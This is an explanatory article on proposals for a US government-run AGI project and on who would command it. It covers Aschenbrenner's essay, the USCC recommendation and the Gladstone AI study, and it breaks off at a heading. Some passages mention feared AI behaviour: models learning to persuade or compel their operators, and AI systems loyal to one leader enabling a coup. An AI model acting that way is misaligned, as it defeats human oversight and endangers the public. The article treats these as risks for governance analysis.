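# Proposals for a Government-Run AGI Project and Who Would Control It

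## What a national AGI project would be, and how to tell who controls it

A national AGI project is a single, government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the United States, private companies do this work today. Since 2024, several essays, plans and scenarios have described the federal government taking it over. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Who would run such a project is less settled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards a US project as too dangerous to attempt. They include how such a project should be led and how it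 could be made accountable to the public.

AGI here means an AI system at least as good as human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to match humans in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Barnett and Scher define it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. By that definition, the person who directs it has an advantage over everyone else, including the rest of their own government.

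Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab makes a model by running a long computation, called the training run, on many thousands of specialized chips. This produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model, so others can gain the ability to use it without any change in the company's ownership.

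### What the state would take over

Nationalization, in the strict sense, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, and it is the most complete form a project could take. As owner, the state would pick the directors and, through them, control the model weights, chips and payroll, though researchers could still resign. Nationalization is also hard to do by presidential order. After President Truman tried to take over the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court's *Youngstown* decision set limits on the president's power to seize industry (NDU Press, 2025). Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a newsletter essay that favors a takeover, adds that Congress declined the next year to renew a provision that let the president requisition property. A president who wanted to own a lab would probably have to buy it or go to Congress.

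The state can also buy part of a company, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. The law is unsettled even here, and Lawfare found no clear basis for the Defense Department's shareholdings in the statutes the department cited. A minority stake brings dividends and perhaps some votes, but it need not give the state any say over what the company trains.

In a merger or joint venture, several labs would pool their researchers, chips and weights in one body, with the government as partner or supervisor. The founding documents would determine how much control the state gets, including how many board seats it has, whether it has a veto, and where the weights are kept. Barnett and Scher also allow for a government building its own lab or picking one company as its champion. Any of these could lead to centralization, the reduction of several frontier projects to one. A government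 might also bring this about without buying any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that federal powers over the distribution of goods and services might let the government corner the supply of computing, which would effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. Lawyers dispute whether those powers extend that far.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law behind the more coercive kinds of defense contracting. Under an ordinary contract, the company keeps its shares and usually its weights, and the government gets the uses that the terms allow. The act lets the president go further. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers. One lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, and agencies use it routinely. The other lets it compel a company to accept contracts and allocate the company's output, and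 presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein also distinguishes two demands the government might make of an AI company. It could ask for the existing model without the contractual limits on its use. The law there is contested, but the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. Or it could ask the company to retrain the model to remove the limits from its behavior. That looks much more like an order for a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize.

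Licensing and access rules let the state decide, or help decide, who may train, release, and use a model, without changing ownership or contracts. A weaker version lets officials see models early but not block them. The executive order of June 2026, for example, set up a voluntary 30-day window in which labs show new models to the government before release, and it required no license. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats outright seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of such measures, and emphasizes custody of the models, authority over release, and the final decision on use.

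Cheng and Katzke (2024) named this middle ground in *Soft Nationalization*. Under soft nationalization, the state directs private labs through contracts, orders, licenses or access rules, without owning them. They list thirteen sets of levers, from oversight and personnel rules to shareholdings, and expect Washington to use them one after another as its security worries grow, with a full takeover as a last resort. In the discussion under their essay, one of them remarked that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. A government could also own every share in a lab and still depend on the few executives who understand what the lab has built.

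### Six questions and a count

Since the legal form settles so little, it is more useful to ask about particular powers:

- Who appoints and dismisses the project's leaders?
- Who may order a training run, and who may stop one?
- Who holds the model weights?
- Whose instructions does the model put first?
- Who outside the project may inspect it?
- When does the arrangement end, and who decides that it has ended?

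Who can start a training run and who can stop one are separate questions. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run for a short time, and would let the president halt one alone, but would require a supermajority of an expert board before the project moved past a checkpoint. Letting so many people halt a run is good protection against an accident, but much less against someone who already has a finished model and intends to use it.

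The question about instructions is specific to AI. Developers train a model to follow a model specification, a set of written rules that includes whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. The model might therefore refuse an order from an officer who has lawful custody of its weights. Anyone who can rewrite the specification and retrain the model can remove that obstacle, which is why Rozenshtein's distinction between changing a contract and changing a model also matters outside court.

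Inspectors need both access and expertise. A congressional committee with every legal right to ask questions learns little if its members lack security clearances or have nobody who can understand the answers. An end date also matters, because a project that begins as an emergency measure without one leaves its own leaders to judge when the emergency is over.

Together, the answers determine the size of the deciding group, which is the smallest number of people whose agreement is enough to order a use of the system, taking into account any power to dismiss and replace others. A five-member board that acts by majority vote has a deciding group of three. If the president can remove members at will and replace them immediately, the deciding group is one, even if the board's charter requires a majority. If removal requires proof of misconduct and replacements need the Senate's consent, the deciding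 group is three again. This count leaves out the people who carry out orders. They can stall or refuse, but that check weakens as AI systems take over their work.

### The chain of command for the atomic bomb

Most accounts of a national AGI project borrow their outline from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Its authority began with one man, President Franklin Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as he could on research but to come back before going into production, and said he himself could find a way to pay for the project. Bush sent a fuller report in November, which Roosevelt returned in January 1942 with a handwritten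 OK and advice to keep it in Bush's own safe.

Broad policy was the responsibility of what histories call the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Harvard president James Conant, a chemist. In June 1942 the group recommended a large expansion in which the Army would build the plants, and Roosevelt approved. Stimson then picked General Leslie Groves to run the program. In his *Statement on the Atomic Bomb* (1945), issued on the day the public learned of Hiroshima, Stimson said that Groves had complete executive charge and reported directly to him and Marshall.

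A Military Policy Committee sat between Groves and the policy group. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. Its remit covered the development, production and use of the bomb. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a Department of Energy history, records Bush's hope that the committee would bring scientists closer to the decisions. Groves, whom the committee supervised, sat with it and carried out its policies as its executive officer. The largest decisions still went to Roosevelt. Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), a report for the committee that December, recommended that Roosevelt include at least $315 million in his estimates to Congress and give instructions on sharing information with the British and on the postwar position. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December.

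J. Robert Oppenheimer, who planned and directed the Los Alamos laboratory, sat on neither body. In 1945 he and three other physicists advised a new Interim Committee on atomic policy, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that they were not full members and that their advice was not binding.

The Manhattan Project relied on contracts, which let the government control what companies made without owning the companies. DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, all on government land. Staff had to assign their patent rights to the government.

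On paper, the group that decided whether to use the bomb had two members. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) summarizes the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed in August 1943. Under it, neither country would use the weapon against a third without the other's consent. Everyone else on the American side could advise Roosevelt, but he didn't need their agreement. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the body that joined the two governments, record that the British consented on 4 July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan. By then their consent carried little weight, since the plants were American and Groves had written in April that Japan had always been the target and that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August.

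### Who knew, and when

Roosevelt personally ordered that the Manhattan Project be kept secret, so its funding had to pass through Congress without revealing the project. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the funds had come from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a budget line called "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for *The New York Times*, traced $800 million of it to the 1944 military spending bill. She said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she had found no real debate in the record about what the bill contained.

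Some members of Congress did try to find out about the project. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending decided to visit Hanford, but the War Department refused. In February 1945, Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson, whose budget line was paying for the project, met with Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know its nature. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

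Stimson conceded after Hiroshima that Congress had been unable to keep a close check on the Manhattan Project's $1.95 billion of spending. Scientists and industrial leaders had reviewed the key phases instead, but the project itself had brought them in.

Some people knew more about the bomb than others, and the accounts differ slightly. Statecraft reports that seven or eight legislators knew the secret, while Groves, writing at the time, named seven. The dates below also draw on the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* and the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

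| When | Who | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 1941 | Vice President Wallace | The uranium research, then the likely cost and duration of a bomb project | Department of Energy |
| About early 1944 | Four senators and three House leaders | The general purpose of the project | Groves; Patterson for the date |
| From the end of 1944 | Certain commanders in the Pacific | That the project existed, on Groves's recommendation | U.S. Army Center of Military History |
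| February 1945 | A House appropriations subcommittee | That $1.2 billion had gone to a secret project important to winning the war | Patterson |
| After Roosevelt's death in April 1945 | Truman, by then president | The program as a whole | National Constitution Center |

Truman is the most telling case in this list. Wallace had known since 1941 and had sat in the policy group. Truman succeeded him as vice president in January 1945 and spent nearly twelve weeks in office without a full briefing. Roosevelt had chosen to include Wallace personally, and that access did not pass to Truman with the office, even though Truman was next in line to command the weapon. The secrecy extended beyond enemies. Groves noted that Soviet diplomats and agents had been seeking details since early 1943, about a year before the War Department told the Speaker of the House.

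The atomic bomb program came under civilian control about seventeen months after Hiroshima. Stimson's Interim Committee, formed in 1945 after Roosevelt's death, was to recommend a postwar organization. Meanwhile, the Army kept the program in what the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) describes as a postwar trusteeship. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took over at the start of 1947. The act took the plants and the stockpile away from the Army, but the president still decided whether to use a bomb.

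## The case for a government project in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the United States to treat AGI much as it treated the atomic bomb. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. He says OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). That June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. In its fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*, he argues that the federal government will take charge of building superintelligence and that startups are not fit to do it.

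### Why not leave it to the labs?

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. In an earlier chapter, *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks superintelligent systems working on weapons could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would give as great an advantage as the coalition had. A few months might be enough if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms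 of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. He therefore sees building AGI as defense work, even if a private company does it.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complains that labs compare their security with that of other startups when they should be preparing for theft by China's Ministry of State Security. A thief who copied the weights would have the finished system, and one who copied the research methods could train another. Proper protection would mean vetting researchers, watching them constantly, moving them into a SCIF (a facility secured for classified work) and defending the data centers against attack. He argues that only the government can provide much of this, and that security alone is "in some sense" sufficient to require a government project. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he would still want a national project if China did not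 exist and the only other contenders, such as Iran and North Korea, were not close behind. Aschenbrenner answered that Russia, Iran and North Korea would remain a threat, but granted that the government could have been less involved if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival.

Aschenbrenner argues that a single national project with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to delay for safety, whereas competing labs have commercial reasons to press on when test results look bad. He imagines a decision in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when measurements of a model's behavior are ambiguous, the next generation might go wrong, and a three-month delay would help. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for choices like this, which he compares to fighting a war.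 He adds that only a state could assemble an alliance of democracies and enforce rules against the spread of superintelligence to hostile governments. He admits that he isn't confident the government would handle any of this competently.

Aschenbrenner then argues against leaving private companies in command of superintelligence. He thinks a chief executive who controlled it could plausibly overthrow the US government. He adds in a footnote that the executive wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. A single unvetted employee might also misuse the system without anyone noticing. He compares the problem to nuclear weapons, where Americans restrain the government through courts, laws, and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by giving companies arsenals of their own.

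He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over new designs. American checks and balances have lasted more than two centuries, while the AI labs' special governance arrangements, he writes, collapsed at their first test. He means OpenAI, whose board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and, as Dubach recounts, took him back within five days.

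These reasons call for different amounts of state control. Security guards and staff vetting would protect the model weights without giving officials any say over what a lab trains. A power to order delays would address the safety concern, and a licensing system could provide that power if officials acted fast enough. Only the fear of a coup bears directly on who should be in charge, and it is a reason to prevent any one person from having sole control.

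### A forecast with dates

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to AGI as it did to the coronavirus in early 2020, when officials ignored the threat for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in a 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

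| When | What Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI outperforms PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| By 2027/28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project gets under way, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location |
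| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is in progress |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

He has since moved the last date forward. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that he also backs Anthropic in his latest letter to investors. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment firm named after the essay, and Dubach argues that readers should know this because Aschenbrenner's policy advocacy could raise the value of his holdings. An investor who backs a frontier lab also has an interest in whether a national project leaves the lab's shareholders in place. On the political half of the forecast, Dubach found in May 2026 that the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions, though the later deadlines were still ahead.

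Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that the project will happen, whether or not it's a good thing. He told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about it. Yet in *Situational Awareness* he also calls it the only sane option. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this shift from prediction to endorsement in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The shift matters for the question of control because the prediction is very broad. On the podcast, Aschenbrenner said it could come true through outright nationalization, a public-private partnership, a contracting relationship or a government project that absorbs the researchers. These arrangements would put very different people in charge. Even if he is right that the state will step in, that would not show that any of those people should be in charge.

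### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner repeatedly calls for a "sane chain of command" without saying who belongs to it. He wants democratic government to control superintelligence as it controls the military, which in the United States would put the president at the top, but he gives the president no particular powers. Near the end of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a single leader, "whoever they put in charge," without identifying "they." This person would have to build AGI, mobilize industry to make hundreds of millions of chips, keep out spies, manage a hundred million AI systems and help rebuild the armed forces. Groves, pictured nearby with Oppenheimer, had a smaller job running the Manhattan Project and answered to Stimson and Marshall.

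Aschenbrenner expects that the AI companies would probably survive and work with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the large cloud computing firms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compared the arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government backed private vaccine makers with advance purchase commitments. He said the AI companies would play the leading role, and suggested that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim all their computing power.

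The Boeing comparison overlooks who can use the finished product. When Boeing delivers a bomber, Air Force crews fly it, and Boeing's executives can't. But a lab that has trained a superintelligence under contract may still hold the weights, run the computers and employ the only people who understand the model. Aschenbrenner partly acknowledges this in a footnote. He writes that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his version of the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of this kind. Although his case rests on the danger of a chief executive with superintelligence, he proposes no way to stop executives from using the model without orders if they keep the weights.

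Aschenbrenner was no clearer when Patel worried about putting the project inside the military. He asked in reply whether Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's secretive aircraft design unit, is part of the military, and added, "They call the shots." By "they" he could have meant the generals or the engineers. He also said that intelligence agencies would at the very least have to run the labs' security, and would already be controlling access to everything. That would give intelligence officials some control over the system even if they were outside the chain of command, because an agency that decides who may enter the building and who keeps a clearance can remove a researcher or an executive without a board vote.

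The labs would also merge "voluntarily", a word Aschenbrenner puts in quotation marks. He compares the merger to the safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. Patel asked who would make the major technical decisions after three teams with different methods merged. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google, which had merged its Brain and DeepMind groups without disaster. But Google already owned both groups, so one management could settle any dispute between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no common boss, and until someone appoints one, nobody has clear authority to start or stop the national project's training runs.

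Congress has a larger role in the plan than it had in the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner thinks it will have to be involved because the project needs trillions of dollars, and he also wants checks and balances. Congress's power to refuse money is greatest before the data centers exist. Once the government has paid for them and the model is running, a vote against funding might block the next expansion but leave the president with a working superintelligence.

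Allies are the other outside check. Aschenbrenner wants an inner group of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement, with Britain (for DeepMind), Japan and South Korea (for the chip supply chain) and core NATO members. A requirement of mutual consent would formally give foreign governments a say in decisions. But he also wants the computing clusters in the United States, so the allies would not have custody of the system they were supposed to restrain, much as Britain did not have custody of the bomb by July 1945. They could withhold chips or manufacturing equipment, but this would be slow to affect a system that already works. The Quebec Agreement's consent requirement also covered only the bomb's use against other countries. Under a similar rule, an ally could veto strikes on China but would have no say if a president used the system against Americans.

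### What he leaves open

Near the end of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances on a government project would work and what a sane chain of command would look like. He acknowledges that these questions have received almost no attention, and elsewhere he puts off discussing the details.

Aschenbrenner's most specific proposal is in a footnote. He suggests requiring Senate confirmation for key officials in the AGI project, because Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Confirmation would make the leader's name public and let senators question the nominee before the appointment. But he doesn't say who could fire the leader. If the president could, one person would still have the final say, even over a leader the Senate had confirmed.

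The chapter also does not settle whose instructions the AI systems would put first. Aschenbrenner addressed this only on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that developers would program AIs to follow the Constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. Mowshowitz replied that this would fail even if it succeeded technically, but did not explain why. One difficulty is that people disagree about what the Constitution allows, and courts often take months or years to decide. A model facing a disputed order would have to act as a constitutional judge itself, wait for a court, or accept the opinion of government lawyers who work for the president. Relying on those lawyers would make its refusal depend on the person it is supposed to refuse. Whoever controls retraining could also change the model's answer. Still, the idea would put a check inside the system just as human staff disappear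 from it, which makes its omission from the chapter more surprising.

Aschenbrenner says nothing about outside inspection, and his security plan would make it harder. The researchers would work in a SCIF under constant monitoring, with extreme vetting and less freedom to leave. Those measures would keep out reporters, independent auditors and most congressional staff as well as spies. A researcher who saw the system being misused would have few people to tell and might commit a crime by telling them. His wish for secrecy conflicts here with his wish for checks, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

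The project's end date is equally vague. Once the initial danger has passed and the world is stable, Aschenbrenner expects companies to pursue civilian uses on their own, as Boeing did when it turned bomber technology into the 707 airliner. The government would keep the military uses permanently. He doesn't say who would declare the danger over, and the project's leaders would lose power if they declared it over.

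Patel pressed him on this point. Boeing sold airliners because it wanted money from people outside the defense industry. Patel asked why a project with its own robot factories and technology decades ahead would need to trade with anyone. Aschenbrenner called that a separate question of how to distribute wealth, and said, "I don't know. That'll be rough." It is also a question about control, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' labor and taxes doesn't have to bargain with them and can put off the end of the emergency for as long as it likes.

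### From a chief executive to a president

Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a government project would have the same capabilities as a private lab, so whoever ran the government could use them for a coup too. He named Donald Trump, whom he thought the most likely president in 2025, and asked why anyone who wouldn't trust Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with superintelligence should trust Trump with it.

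Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the government already has overwhelming force. The US military could kill nearly every civilian in the country, but it doesn't, because institutions restrain the people who command it. No company has had power on that scale, so nobody knows whether a company's internal checks would hold. Patel objected that American institutions have come close to breaking several times, and that dictatorship is the normal condition of mankind. Aschenbrenner answered that those institutions had held, while the AI lab's arrangements had failed at the first attempt.

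That record comes from a time when commanders needed people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to use the army against the country must persuade officers and soldiers to go along, and Aschenbrenner counts their refusal among the checks he trusts. But in his footnote about chief executives, he assumes that this kind of check disappears because AI has replaced the staff. He doesn't explain why automation would free a chief executive from relying on employees but leave a president dependent on soldiers. The 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* applies the point to both, warning that military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them.

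In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner describes a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force, and concludes that such a leader would face no more risk of coups or popular rebellions. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city, but they can't patrol it or search it for dissidents, so the existing arsenal is a weak guide to what a president could do with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner adds that anyone who has this power will find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use it, but he hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Framers.

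The OpenAI episode also fits his argument less neatly than he suggests. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but Dubach notes that about 700 employees then threatened to resign. Mowshowitz treats that threat as decisive, since the company was nothing without its people. The board's formal power failed because the people who did the work wouldn't accept its use. This suggests that a court or a Senate committee would struggle to restrain a president whose workers were machines under his own control. Mowshowitz asks whether Congress and the courts have the keys to the system and, if not, how they would check anyone.

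Some differences between presidents and chief executives support Aschenbrenner's case. A president faces elections, a fixed term, impeachment and judges with lifetime appointments, while a chief executive may face only a board and some shareholders. But a chief executive who wanted to rule the country would first have to defeat the government, whereas a president would already lawfully command the armed forces and the police agencies. Giving the president control of the superintelligence as well would remove a rival who might resist.

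Aschenbrenner's appeal to Burke is awkward because a merged national lab would itself be a new and untested institution, even under a long-established government. Dubach argues that Burke's reasoning favors stronger governance at the labs, slower state involvement and several firms working in parallel, and weighs against rapid centralization under one chain of command. Aschenbrenner can reply that a fast intelligence explosion leaves no time for slow change. He remains interested in Burke; Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, reports him saying that AI could bring the kind of upheaval Burke warned about.

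The argument against giving a chief executive sole command also applies to a president. Aschenbrenner's case for the state compares a company whose checks have failed with a government whose checks still work. For the comparison to be fair, he would have to show how Congress, the courts or the allies could stop an order after the project had automated the people who now carry orders out, but he left that question for later.

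### "Regardless of the Administration"

Aschenbrenner lists what the country will need the government for and adds in parentheses that this holds "regardless of the Administration." The remark is plausible as a prediction, because a president of either party will want a say over superintelligence if it is a decisive weapon. Mowshowitz doubts even this prediction, since officials may not grasp what is happening until they have lost control of events.

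As advice, Aschenbrenner's case for a government project needs more support. His premises about espionage and military power show that some tasks require a state, but not that every administration would carry them out better than private labs under tight security rules. Administrations vary in competence and in respect for courts and Congress, and Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" in any case. His conclusion follows only if the checks on presidential power would hold against the worst president the country might elect, or if the private path is so dangerous that a government project would be better even under that president. Patel disputed the first condition. The second depends on how close the rivals are and how fast the technology moves, and Patel said he would prefer private companies if it moved more slowly than Aschenbrenner expects.

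The sense of emergency also weakens the checks that the remark relies on. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warned that leaders who believe the race is existential and nearly over could rationalize almost anything, including nationalizing the labs. His doubts about the pace of AI have aged badly, but this warning is stronger if Aschenbrenner is right about it. During an intelligence explosion, a president could tell Congress and the courts that a week's delay might lose the race, and they would have no independent way to verify the claim.

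Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* starts from similar premises, that the race with China is existential and that the United States must automate its military and government to stay ahead. But Fisher thinks that doing so without strengthening oversight at the same time would give leaders so much power that Americans might never be free again. On his view, support for a government project should depend on the limits that come with it. Aschenbrenner waives that condition when he writes "regardless of the Administration."

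If the project starts by 2027/28 and the intelligence explosion is under way in 2028/29, as Aschenbrenner expects, the presidential election of November 2028 and the inauguration of January 2029 would fall during the explosion. The outgoing president would have to hand over the most powerful weapon ever built, possibly to an opponent, while its capabilities were changing every week. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how that handover would work.

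## What the more detailed plans say about who commands

Within fifteen months of Aschenbrenner's essay, other writers had published versions of his idea that were more official or more detailed. The most official of these says the least about who would be in charge.

### A program with contracts but no director

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and they listed this proposal first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that they considered most significant. They defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That comes close to superintelligence, so the program's commander would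 control far more than a large digital workforce.

The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense assign AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders. A supplier has to fill a DX order before its other work. This would not require a takeover of any company.

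Both steps strengthen the executive branch without settling who in it would be in charge. The secretary of defense's only role is to assign the rating. The commissioners named no director, board or inspector, and they didn't say who would keep the model weights.

They were much more precise about a smaller body three items further down the list. To tighten export controls, they proposed a task force with its own budget and staff that would report to the national security advisor and draw its members from five departments and the intelligence agencies. They also wanted the Commerce Department to inform congressional committees within 30 days of licensing an export to a company on its restricted list. They proposed no specific right for Congress to be told if the national project had built a superintelligence.

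Multiyear contracts would also weaken Congress's control over the project's funding. If an agency has committed the government for several years, a later Congress with doubts about the project would find it harder and more expensive to stop.

Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner they quoted, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Michael Kuiken, who had brought the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. "We sort of left that to the executive branch," he said. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The commissioners did not propose a hierarchy like the one Roosevelt had placed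 over those contracts.

Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week." His answer was about which country should have AGI and left open who within that country should command it. The commissioners' 2025 report had the same focus. They predicted that "whoever leads" in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

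If Congress had enacted the 2024 recommendation as written, the program would have been part of the executive branch, with no special rules about its leader. The president could have chosen that leader and dismissed them at will, so the deciding group would have been the president alone.

### A year of interviews at Gladstone AI

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the chain of command as one of the main problems a national project would have to solve. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading labs. They also asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own the project.

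These interviews give them more practical evidence than the other plans have. But most of the people they quote are anonymous, and the published version has many redactions, so outsiders can't check the quotes or judge how typical they are. The choice of interviewees may also have shaped the conclusions. A former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence would "be a weapon for all intents and purposes", a view one might expect from someone with that background. Some lab employees also wanted the state involved. During an earlier investigation, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside on a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalization.

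Their discussion of command assumes that the project succeeds in keeping its secrets and learning to control a superintelligence. In that case, they write, "a few people will find themselves in control of a world-defining technology." One person at a computer might then be able to launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else agreeing or even knowing. That person could also use the system to deceive or persuade their own superiors into giving way. Automation would shrink the group in control further. One researcher, using OpenAI as an example, told the authors that the inner circle might eventually be just the company's president, Greg Brockman.

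Harris and Harris apply this worry to both companies and governments. One researcher told them that the unnamed chief executive of a leading lab would be among the worst people to run a government AI project. They then interviewed several others who had dealt with him professionally, and most broadly agreed. On the government side, they warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody intended that when making the appointment. They are more even-handed than Aschenbrenner, who worried mainly about chief executives, but they say less about the president who could appoint and dismiss that person.

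They want checks in place before anyone needs them, because a small group that already controlled the system could corrupt the whole project. They think good people would not be enough, because power corrupts and even models short of superintelligence might learn to persuade or compel their operators. They also want the project to be able to halt development if there is evidence of a serious security breach, if control looks too difficult, or if oversight is close to failing. They don't say who would have the authority to do so.

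Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as their model. Nuclear specialists told them that launch authority doesn't always begin with the president. In some circumstances base commanders or similar personnel have it, subject to further checks, so that they can respond quickly. Harris and Harris suggest that cyber operators in an AI project could likewise make certain narrow decisions on the spot and pass larger ones up to someone with more democratic accountability.

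Delegation of this kind saves time, but it lets more people act alone without enlarging the group that decides. Nuclear weapons are also an odd model for a system that no single person should be able to use unchecked, since an American president needs nobody's consent to order a strike. The authors themselves note that the operator of a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while the user of an AI system can ask it for almost anything. They want some way to validate the instructions that users give the most dangerous models, but they don't specify one.

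Much of the rest of their design is a list of questions. How many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision, and which decisions are major? Who would check the people in the chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence? How could the project remove a compromised leader through a procedure that couldn't itself be compromised? After a year of work, the authors had not answered how many people should sign off or how to remove a leader, so the size of the deciding group remains unknown. They observe, fairly, that nobody has ever designed oversight for a project like this.

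They are firmer about how information should reach the overseers. They want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers instead of relying on its leaders. Dozens of people in government and the labs had complained to them that company policy teams filter what officials hear. They would also protect whistleblowers, impose a duty to report problems, and bar any team member from querying a highly persuasive model alone. This last restriction is the closest they come to a two-person rule, though its stated purpose is to guard against persuasion by the model, not deliberate misuse by a user.

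### Who would run it and who would pay

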